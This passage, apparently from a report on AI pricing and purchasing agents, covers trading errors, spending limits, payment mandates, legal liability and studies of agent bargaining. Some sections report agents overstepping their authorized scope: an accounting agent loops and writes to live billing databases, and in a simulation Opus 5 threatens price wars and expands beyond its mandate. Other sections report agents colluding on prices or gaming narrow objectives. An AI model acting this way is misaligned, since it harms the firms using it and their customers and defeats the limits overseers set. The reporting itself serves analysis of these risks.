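The blocks and suspensions stopped about 94% of the original value, but the remaining orders were still worth more than 400 times what the trader had intended. Citigroup lost $48 million, and would probably have lost more if the trading program hadn't spread the sales over the day. That slow pace worked like a rate limit and gave the trader time to notice an unexpected position after 11 minutes and cancel the orders about three minutes later.

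The people responsible for monitoring helped less. Alerts about 284 large orders went to a desk covering for colleagues on leave, and it didn't escalate them. Another team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, then followed up four hours later.

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets of shares above a set total value. The cap was $4 billion. The FCA concludes that a block of this kind in London would have prevented the incident. But $4 billion is 69 times the value of the intended sale. If the trader had used the right box and typed one extra zero, the order would have been worth $580 million, and only warnings could have stopped it. Selling all of it at the same rate of loss would have cost about $20 million. After the incident, Citigroup introduced the $4 billion cap in London and lowered the block on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

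### When limits fail or cause harm

Many small actions can pass a limit that applies to each one. The 291 Citigroup orders that passed the first blocks averaged about $670 million, a third of the cap. A shopper who lets an agent spend $50 at a time could lose $2,000 in 40 purchases. A cap on each purchase therefore needs to be combined with a daily or weekly cap on total spending.

A price band can block the right price when the market has really changed. Suppose a petrol station buys fuel at $3.00 a gallon and sells 5,000 gallons a day at $3.30. Its software can't change the price by more than 5% a day. If the wholesale price jumps to $3.60, the software can charge at most $3.465 that day. The station loses $675 on its usual 5,000 gallons, and more if the low price attracts extra drivers. The software can't charge $3.90, which would restore the old margin, until the fourth day.

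A firm that widens the band in a volatile market has to narrow it again afterwards. Citigroup's trading program suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised that threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new level for more than two years, and the program suspended only eight orders during the 2022 error. An expiry date on the change would have forced a review.

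Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if a major share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Both times, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

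An investor who needed cash that day had a reason to sell before the circuit breaker closed the market. That reason grew stronger as the index's fall approached 7%, and each sale brought the closure nearer. Investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so it is unclear how much of the selling the circuit breaker caused. In the Flash Crash of 2010, by contrast, a five-second pause in futures trading seems to have helped. After such a short pause, investors could still sell the same day.

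Halting linked markets separately can spread disruption between them. American exchanges pause trading in a share or fund for several minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, and on 24 August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Many of these pauses involved exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade as a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, some of the holdings were paused or hadn't opened yet, so traders couldn't value the funds reliably or complete both halves of the trade. Many withdrew, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which triggered more pauses.

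A retailer could have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If it halts its buying agent but leaves its selling agent running, it may sell goods it can't replace.

### Payment mandates

The payment step is a natural place to put a hard limit on AI agents that buy things. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced payment credentials for agents. The card network replaces the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number that only a particular agent can use. The customer can attach conditions to the token, such as a maximum amount, and the payment system can refuse a purchase that breaks them.

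Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also announced in 2025, adds a signed record of what the customer approved. The record consists of "mandates", each with a digital signature that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. In the original design, a purchase works as follows:

1. The customer describes what they want, and the agent turns this into an intent mandate with conditions such as the type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. If the agent is going to buy while the customer is away, the customer signs this mandate in advance.
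2. The agent chooses a product, and the seller signs a cart with the exact items and price.
3. If the customer is present, they check the cart and sign it too. Otherwise, the cart has to fit the conditions in the intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.
5. The bank approves or refuses the payment, and the signed mandates remain as evidence in case of a dispute.

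This protects against an agent that exceeds its budget or a seller that changes the price after the customer signs, but it doesn't ensure a good purchase. A customer who authorizes up to $200 for headphones may pay $199 for a pair that costs $120 elsewhere. Many of the wrong purchases in Visa's shopping test could have fit within a spending limit. A signature also doesn't prove that the customer noticed a mistake in what the agent wrote, any more than a click on "OK" proved that Citigroup's trader had read the total.

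Five agents with separate $200 mandates can spend $1,000 of the same customer's money unless the bank or card network enforces a combined cap. Card limits also don't prevent losses that involve no card payment. A selling agent can cut every price to zero, as the one in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did, or an agent can sign a bad supply contract that the firm then has to pay by invoice.

### A runaway accounting agent

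A payment mandate also doesn't cover the cost of running the agent. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other software in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live business transactions, although nobody had attacked it. Help Net Security attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report that Mandiant, Google Cloud's security company, based partly on its own investigations.

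Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent was trying to reconcile a financial company's ledger. When it reached a corrupted empty value, a formatting tool failed and the agent kept trying to correct the record. Churchill's account is second-hand, and it is hard for outsiders to check because it does not name the company.

On these figures, the agent made at least four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. A rule that stopped it after three failed attempts at the same step would have limited the cost to about $10. A $200 budget would have run out after about 60 calls, or 15 seconds.

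To enforce a budget like this, the software that sends the calls should count them as they happen. InfoQ (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes but may not show its cost in the billing data until a day later. An alert based on the bill would have arrived long after the agent had spent the $50,000. Even the call log could take several minutes to update, and the agent was spending more than $800 a minute.

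A spending cap alone wouldn't have protected the live transactions either, because, according to Churchill, the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. If the agent had been limited to proposing corrections for other software or a person to apply, the loop would have wasted money without changing the records.

### Limits for one purchasing agent

Suppose a small chain of cafés uses an AI agent to buy coffee, milk and cups from approved suppliers. On a normal day it places ten orders averaging $300 each. The chain could start with these limits:

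| Control | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Prices and stock counts no more than a day old | The agent can't order until the data arrive |
| Price ceiling | 15% above the average price paid over the past 90 days | A manager decides |
| Order cap | $1,000 | A manager decides |
| Daily spending cap | $4,500 | The payment system refuses further orders that day |
| Rate limit | 20 orders a day, with no identical orders | The ordering system refuses the order |
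| Running costs | $10 a day and three attempts at a failed step | The agent stops that task and alerts a manager |
| Loss limit | $500 of spoiled or unwanted goods a week | The agent halts |
| Halt | Three refused orders in an hour, or a manager's decision | Staff take over ordering, and the system cancels orders that suppliers haven't shipped |
| Reversal | Suppliers accept cancellations until the next morning | A manager reviews the day's orders each evening |

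The agent can read the limits to plan its orders, but other software enforces them. With the daily spending cap, the agent can spend at most $4,500 a day. The order cap and the rate limit alone would allow 20 orders of $1,000, a total of $20,000.

A spending cap can be too low. Suppose normal daily spending follows a bell curve around $3,000 with a standard deviation of $500, and each unnecessary stop costs $150 in staff time and late deliveries. Over 250 working days a year, a $4,500 cap would stop normal buying about once in three years, while a $4,000 cap would stop it nearly six times a year. The lower cap would cost about $800 more a year in unnecessary stops and save at most $500 each time the agent ran out of control, so it would be worthwhile only if the agent did so about twice a year or more.

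Small, steady errors are harder to stop. If the agent pays 14% too much for everything, it stays within the price ceiling and usually the other limits too. The chain loses $420 a day, or $105,000 over 250 working days, which is about 23 times the most the agent could spend in a single day. After 90 days, the overpayments would also have raised the average used to set the ceiling, so the ceiling would be 31% above the original prices instead of 15%. The chain can prevent this drift by basing the ceiling on an outside figure, such as a wholesale price index or quotes that a manager collects every few months.

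The chain should also try to exceed each limit before the agent places a real order, for example by submitting a $1,500 test order and checking that the system refuses it. A similar test at Knight would have shown that its $2 million limit didn't block anything.

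## Who answers for a price that no person chose

Limits reduce the cost of a bad price, but somebody still has to explain the error and bear the remaining loss. Deciding who should is hard when an agent picked the price, a vendor supplied its data and an employee clicked "accept" on a long list.

Suppose a furniture shop buys a sofa for $600 and has told its pricing agent to charge 1.5 times cost, or $900. One night, software from the agent's vendor drops a zero while importing the shop's costs, so the agent reads the cost as $60 and proposes $90. An employee approves the price along with 399 others in an hour. By morning the shop has sold 40 sofas, 15 to a reseller and the rest to 25 customers who bought one each. If it delivers them all, it loses $510 on each, or $20,400 in total.

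Asking who was responsible can mean asking whose acts or omissions contributed to the loss, who deserves blame, who must find out what happened and tell the people affected, or who is legally liable to pay. The import error, the instruction and the employee's approval all contributed to the loss, but an employee with nine seconds for each price deserves little blame. The shop may have to explain the error and pay for it even if nobody there behaved badly.

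### What each party could have known

The National Law Review points out that the risk of using an agent doesn't rest neatly with one party. It may arise in the model, in the application built around it, in the hosting or in the way the buyer sets everything up. For the sofa, the main parties compare as follows:

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model questions an implausible cost | Test for this weakness and warn vendors |
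| Vendor | That its import can corrupt a figure | Reject a cost that falls 90% overnight |
| Shop | What the sofa cost and what the agent was allowed to do | Block any price cut of more than half |
| Approving employee | That $90 is too little for a sofa | Refuse the price, if the employee noticed it |
| Customer | That $90 might be an error | Ask, or buy only one |

The shop could have prevented the loss most easily, since it knew the true cost and decided how far the agent could cut a price. Comparing the new price with the previous day's would have worked, but a rule against selling below cost would have failed, because the software would have compared the $90 price with the false cost of $60.

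If the model had read the correct cost and still proposed $90, the developer would bear more of the responsibility and the vendor less. The shop's block would have stopped the price in either case.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that harm from a learning machine may leave nobody to hold responsible. His argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
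2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control a particular action.
3. If that action does harm, it would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adapted to the building since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay doesn't even prove the lift was flawed.

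Pricing agents fit the second step for a slightly different reason. A language model can be unpredictable even if it doesn't learn while in use, because its answers vary and nobody can list in advance every situation it will encounter.

One reply is that choosing to delegate is itself an act. Someone at the furniture shop chose to let an agent price sofas with no limit on price cuts, even if nobody chose the $90 price. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap. Matthias concedes part of this in a note, accepting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning. But he also thinks society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as planetary exploration. That defense is much weaker for a shop, which could keep the previous day's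 price.

Another reply is that the shop could foresee this kind of error, even if it couldn't foresee the particular one. A firm that changes 10,000 prices a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong should expect ten errors a day. Matthias answers that a statistic about lifts in general doesn't guarantee how any one lift will behave, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. He has a point about blame, since knowing the average doesn't tell anyone which price to check. He is less convincing about payment, because a firm that accepts ten errors a day in return for cheaper pricing has good reason to expect to pay for them.

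The replies work less well for new kinds of harm. The first firms whose agents kept prices high without being told to could truthfully have said they didn't expect it. Other firms can't say this so easily now that researchers have published such results. Some harm will also remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, but its victims can still be compensated. As Matthias notes, societies already use taxes and insurance to cover accidents that are nobody's fault.

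### When blame falls on the wrong party

In practice, people often blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but adds that designers had given them misleading information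 and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

An employee who approves 400 prices an hour has nine seconds for each one. If a shop disciplines that employee for missing an error but keeps the same procedure, the error will probably happen again. The SEC penalized Knight Capital for its weak controls, even though a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the firm's servers. But a reviewer can still be at fault when software sets the price. Someone who has ten minutes to check the price of one sofa, and the authority to reject it, should notice that it has fallen by 90% since yesterday.

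Managers can also blame the software for their own decisions. Zillow blamed its forecasts for losses that former employees attributed largely to managers ordering higher offers for homes. A landlord who sets software to accept recommended rents automatically has also made a decision, and the RealPage settlement makes that decision easier to trace by requiring landlords to set their own limits. A manager's decision may be harder to see when the agent is a language model. The agent may choose a price of $90 because a manager told it to "clear the sofas by Friday", even though that instruction doesn't mention a price.

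### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Before language models could set prices, courts had already dealt with prices that nobody chose. The Singapore Court of Appeal examined the problem most closely, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the old ones ran out over the next six days. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of not repaying it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

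That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price when it detected too few other orders. The fallback was 10 bitcoins for one ether, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or in some circumstances should have known. But no person on either side knew about these trades when they happened.

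The majority instead asked whether B2C2's programmer, at any point from writing the software to the trades, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price. They also asked whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered the price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

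The dissenting judge called computers "outworkers, not overlords". His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. B2C2 emailed Quoine the morning after the trades with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown", which suggests it thought a fault had caused them. On the judge's view, Quoine could cancel the trades.

The dissent gives the more sensible result for a price 250 times too high, but its test would be harder to apply at twice the market price. The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which matters because software may immediately resell what it buys. According to the dissent, B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Firms that prepare for errors also do better under the majority's rule. Quoine's terms called completed orders irreversible. Its warning that it might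 cancel trades at an "aberrant value" appeared in a separate risk statement, which the trial judge found was not part of the contract. A firm that relies on being able to reverse trades therefore needs to put that right in the contract.

Singapore law could treat the sofa buyers differently from one another. A court can find that a buyer knew of a mistake if the buyer was probably aware of it or deliberately ignored the obvious. That description might fit the reseller who ordered 15 sofas better than a customer who ordered one and hoped it was on clearance. If the shop could cancel only the reseller's order, its loss would fall from $20,400 to $12,750.

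The shop would also have to show that its mistake concerned a term of the sale. The majority in *Quoine* held that the prices were not mistaken terms, because both programs had worked as their owners intended. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would function properly. The sofa shop has a stronger case if it can show that the software malfunctioned, and a weaker one if the agent correctly applied the formula to an outdated cost.

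The programmer test fits language models poorly because it depends on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Nobody writes a language model's prices in advance. If a reseller tells a buying agent to look for pricing errors and order before the shop notices, the instruction shows what the reseller intended. But if the reseller asks only for good deals and the agent recognizes the error, it is unclear whose knowledge should count. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

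### A chatbot's promise

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's statement about a price. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but according to the page it linked to, the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied for the reduced fare and got no refund.

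Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part less than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision was based on negligence, so in theory a firm that had tested its chatbot carefully might win a similar case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Business Law Today notes that the ruling doesn't come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called its analysis rather superficial. Still, the ruling's reasoning would extend naturally to a shop's agent that promises a refund or a discount.

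### American rules on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a party cannot escape a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to that party.

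The 1999 act gives some protection to a person who makes an error while dealing with a firm's software, such as ordering 11 lamps instead of one. The person may be able to cancel if the software offered no chance to correct the order, but must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. Because this rule covers the person's own error, it is less clear whether it would help a customer whose shopping agent ordered the wrong television.

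California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars people and firms sued over AI they "developed, modified, or used" from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The text, available in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), still lets defendants dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to somebody else's fault. A defendant therefore can't use the responsibility gap as a complete answer, but can still use one of the ideas behind it, unforeseeability. The law also doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Suppose the furniture shop sues its vendor for negligence, and their contract doesn't limit such claims. The vendor can't blame the agent's autonomy, but it can point out that the shop set no limit on price cuts.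 If the court puts 60% of the fault on the shop, the shop recovers 40% of its $20,400, or $8,160.

### Records that make an answer possible

In *Quoine*, the judges could examine a fixed program and question the person who wrote it. A firm that uses a language model needs other records to reconstruct a decision:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Instructions and limits, with the author and date of each change | Whether a manager asked for the result |
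| Versions of the model and other software | Whether an update changed the agent's behavior |
| The data the agent received | Whether the price followed from a false cost |
| Messages, tool use and posted prices | What the agent did and promised |
| Approvals, including what the screen showed and for how long | Whether the reviewer had a fair chance to notice |

With these records, an investigator can replay the decision with one thing changed. If the agent proposes $900 when it receives the correct cost, the import error changed the price. Because a language model's output varies, the investigator should repeat each test many times. If the agent offers a steep discount in 70 of 100 replays that include "clear the sofas by Friday", but in only three of 100 that leave it out, the firm can't reasonably blame the model alone. An explanation the agent writes afterward is weaker evidence, because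 it is new text and may not describe what produced the earlier price.

A firm can't replay a decision if the provider has withdrawn the model or changed it without notice. The National Law Review advises buyers to negotiate audit rights and tighter terms on model changes, and to ask whether the vendor logs the agent's activity. Detailed logs may prove that the firm was careless, but a lack of evidence can also cost it money. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it said protected it, so its contractual defense failed. It also didn't show what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way.

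### Who should bear the loss

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it is expected to prevent. For example, a shop might be able to check overnight price cuts for $300 a year. If it has a 5% chance each year of losing $20,400 without the check, the check saves $1,020 a year on average, so leaving it out would be careless. But a customer who has lost $40 can't easily prove what a reasonable pricing system would have included.

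Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Suppose a shop's agent saves it $3,000 a year but, despite every reasonable check, charges 100 customers a year $40 more than the advertised price. Under a negligence rule, the customers would bear the $4,000 loss, so the shop would keep using the agent. Strict liability would shift that loss to the shop, giving it a reason to stop.

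This works for an overcharge because anyone can compare the bill with the advertised price. It works less well when agents keep prices high across a market, because the competitive price is uncertain. A strict rule with uncertain damages could also discourage useful automation.

Insurance spreads a loss without requiring anyone to be at fault. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of a $50,000 claim. If their errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never face more than 20, or $1 million. If all the shops use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of facing $50 million in claims. It would then need much larger reserves or have to exclude shared faults from the policy. Insurance can also make firms less careful, unless the premium depends on their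 limits and records.

For errors that are easy to define, such as charging more than the advertised price, it makes sense for the firm using the agent to repay the customer regardless of fault, because the firm chose to delegate and dealt with the customer. It can then try to recover the money from its vendor or the model's developer. The National Law Review argues that a vendor shouldn't market an agent as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for its unauthorized actions. A large retailer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard ones and may pay for errors that only the vendor or developer could fix.

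## Which failures shrink with capability and which grow with autonomy

A firm that must pay for its agent's errors needs to know which ones a better model will remove. Three things can change separately: how capable the agent is, how much it may do without approval, and how many similar agents trade in the same market.

Suppose an agent places ten orders a day, gets one in 50 wrong and loses $40 on each bad order. A manager who checks every evening finds an average loss of $8. The firm then switches to a model that gets one in 500 wrong, and the average loss falls to 80 cents. Encouraged, the firm lets the agent place 1,000 orders a day, each ten times as large, and checks them once a week. The expected loss between checks is now 7,000 × 1/500 × $400, or $5,600. That is 700 times the original loss, even though the agent loses a tenth as much per dollar it spends.

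Each middle column in this table changes one of the three and keeps the other two fixed.

| Failure | More capability | More autonomy | More agents like it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips and loss-making deals | Much rarer | More lost before a check | Little effect | Good, from simulations |
| Regime shift | Mixed results | More stock bought on old forecasts | Many firms may have to sell at once | Good for Opendoor, mixed for language models |
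| Adverse selection and winner's curse | Smaller losses, but good deals still missed without more information | More bad purchases before the first resale | More rival bidders worsen the curse | Strong theory, few tests of new models |
| Narrow objective | More ways to exploit it, though conduct varies by model | More ways to act on it | Unclear | Moderate, mostly from one benchmark |
| Manipulation | Simple tricks fail more often | Each success costs more | One trick may work on many firms | Moderate, but nobody has measured the spread |
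| Runaway loops | Varies by model | Faster decisions can deepen a fall | Stronger or weaker, depending on the model | Good for 2010, simulations since |
| High prices without an agreement | No steady trend | Possible only if agents set prices | Depends on the model and set-up | Simulations, and one field study of older software |
| Correlated errors | Smaller but more alike | Larger positions to sell together | Errors cancel out less | Moderate, with a disputed measure |
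| Inattentive review | Rarer errors may be harder to spot | Less time for each decision | Little effect | Moderate |

### Errors that better models make less often

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on a simple bidding problem. Each model saw what an item was worth to it and the estimated chance of winning at each of five or seven bids. For example, if the item is worth $100, and bids of $60, $70 and $80 win 50%, 70% and 80% of the time, the expected profits are $20, $21 and $16, so $70 is the best bid.

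Arithmetic was a minor problem even at this size. In five of the six models, it explained at most 5% of the shortfall against an exact calculator, or 17% on a pessimistic count. More often, a model worked out the best bid correctly and then chose a different one, typically the highest. Cutting the reasoning short also hurt performance. When five of the models could write about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, they recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over a model that doesn't reason at all. For most of them, the extra reasoning cost about a cent per decision. Some apparent lack of capability therefore depends on how much reasoning a firm chooses to pay for.

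More capable models also agree to fewer contracts that lose money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over quantity and payment, using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest almost never. However, each agent had its profit formula in its instructions. An agent that hasn't looked up its costs, like the one that sold tungsten cubes in Project Vend, can still agree to a loss even if its reasoning is sound.

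Naive trust in suppliers probably declines with capability too. Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the company had gone out of business. It also paid $2.40 for cans of soda. Later models have scored much higher in the same simulation by bargaining. The evidence that naive discounts decline with capability is weaker, because Project Vend's second phase changed the agent's tools and procedures as well as the model.

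### What capability doesn't supply

GPT-4o, by now an old model, suffered from the winner's curse in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025). Winners lost money on average in every first-price auction, and the average loss more than doubled as the number of bidders rose from four to seven. A more capable bidder could learn to bid less. In the earlier iBuyer example, a wider spread eliminated the loss without any new information, but fewer owners accepted. Skill alone can therefore stop an agent from losing money to better-informed sellers. To make the good purchases it loses by offering less, the agent needs to know what the sellers know, such as the age of the roof.

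An agent also has to use the information it has. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that negotiating agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted, but rarely used this to trade a concession on one point for a gain on another. Opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side had more influence on the result.

Models still struggle when conditions change. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using decades of past results to build forecasts. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The rules required a bet on every match day, but a model could have kept nearly all its money by betting a penny each time.

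Under the usual formula for sizing bets, a small forecasting error can become a large loss. A bettor who thinks an even-money bet has a 55% chance of winning should stake 10% of the available money. If the true chance is 50%, the right stake is zero, and 120 such bets would typically shrink the money by about 45%. Bookmakers' odds are hard to beat and include a margin of about 5%, so the models' losses are partly due to the difficulty of the task. But the models were also slow to change failing strategies, and giving Claude Opus 4.6 the research literature on betting didn't help.

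A more capable agent can find more ways to exploit a gap in its instructions, but whether it uses them seems to depend on how the developer trained it. The vending simulations only partly support the claim that a more capable agent always pursues a narrow objective harder, because the highest-scoring agent never lied.

### Authority, speed and scope

Autonomy increases losses mostly by letting an agent spend more before somebody stops it. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, a rate set by how fast its router could trade rather than by the quality of its code. An agent with ten times the budget can lose ten times as much, whether the cause is a bad forecast, a forged document or a corrupted cell in a ledger.

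Several reports in 2026 described agents acting outside their authorized scope. This matters for spending authority because a budget in the instructions restrains only an agent that follows them. In a business simulation described by Inc. Russia, Opus 5 was supposed to run one vending machine but began selling wholesale to its competitors. It offered them discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, threatened a price war if they refused, and planned to install a second machine. The models knew they were in a simulation, so this isn't a forecast of what Opus 5 would do with a real company's money.

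### Project Deal

Most negotiation studies use imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real ones, such as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each had a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee's answers became the instructions for their own agent, which had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting their owners.

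Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. They learned which market was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

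In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic could assign the models at random but not the deals, so the estimates may overstate Opus agents' bargaining skill if they found better opportunities.

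The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance. But with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so some may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect. Participants could also compare the results of all four markets side by side. A real customer sees only one result, so would find a difference harder to notice.

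Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, an error a single question would have prevented.

The participants were colleagues who volunteered to trade small items with Anthropic's money, and nobody had much reason to cheat. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model can get better prices from a weaker one of the same family, but it provides little evidence about hostile markets.

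### Stronger and weaker counterparts

Anthropic's estimates imply that each side of a sale gains by upgrading from Haiku to Opus, whatever the other side does, but that if both upgrade, the price changes by only 23 cents. An agent's advantage in a negotiation therefore depends on its counterpart's ability. A firm that tests its agent against its suppliers' current agents doesn't learn how well the agent will do after the suppliers upgrade.

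*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models of the same family got better deals, although in its tests the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. It is harder to predict which model will do better when they come from different companies. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between the strongest models of different providers, Google's Gemini took 67% of the gains from trade as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen, also highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller.

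The instructions gave each agent a number for how much value it lost with every round of delay, and this number influenced the split most. This seems to conflict with the result on aggressive bargaining in Project Deal, but a stated loss from waiting is more specific than a request to be tough. If a buyer's agent is told to hurry, a patient seller can hold out for a higher price.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that the agent's identity explained two to eight times as much of the variation in its bargaining behavior as the type of counterpart did, which is a reason not to overstate how much that behavior depends on the counterpart. But the counterparts were programs that responded in nearly the same way to every agent, so the test is better evidence about an agent's habits than about how two language models adapt to each other.

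### Many agents of the same kind

Coordination on high prices depends on the model as well as the number of sellers. In the tests described earlier, prices were highest with three agents and much lower with five. *Who Leads and Who Collects* kept the number at four and changed the model, using the cheapest one from each of four providers. Markets of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. All four models came from the same price tier, so differences in skill probably don't explain the wide range.

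Mixing the models didn't reliably help buyers. Two Gemini agents tended to raise prices in a mixed market, and two GPT agents kept any market from settling. Only the market with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Skilled agents can also break up coordination. Inc. Russia reports that in the vending arena, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks and then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements.

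When agents' errors are correlated, extra agents add little independent judgment. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents using the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred to only about 1.5. A market of ten agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

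Buying models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation comes from chance outcomes rather than shared mistakes. If two perfect forecasters give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 60 points, though neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such figure depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. The correlations also can't be used to estimate how wrong a whole market's prices would be.

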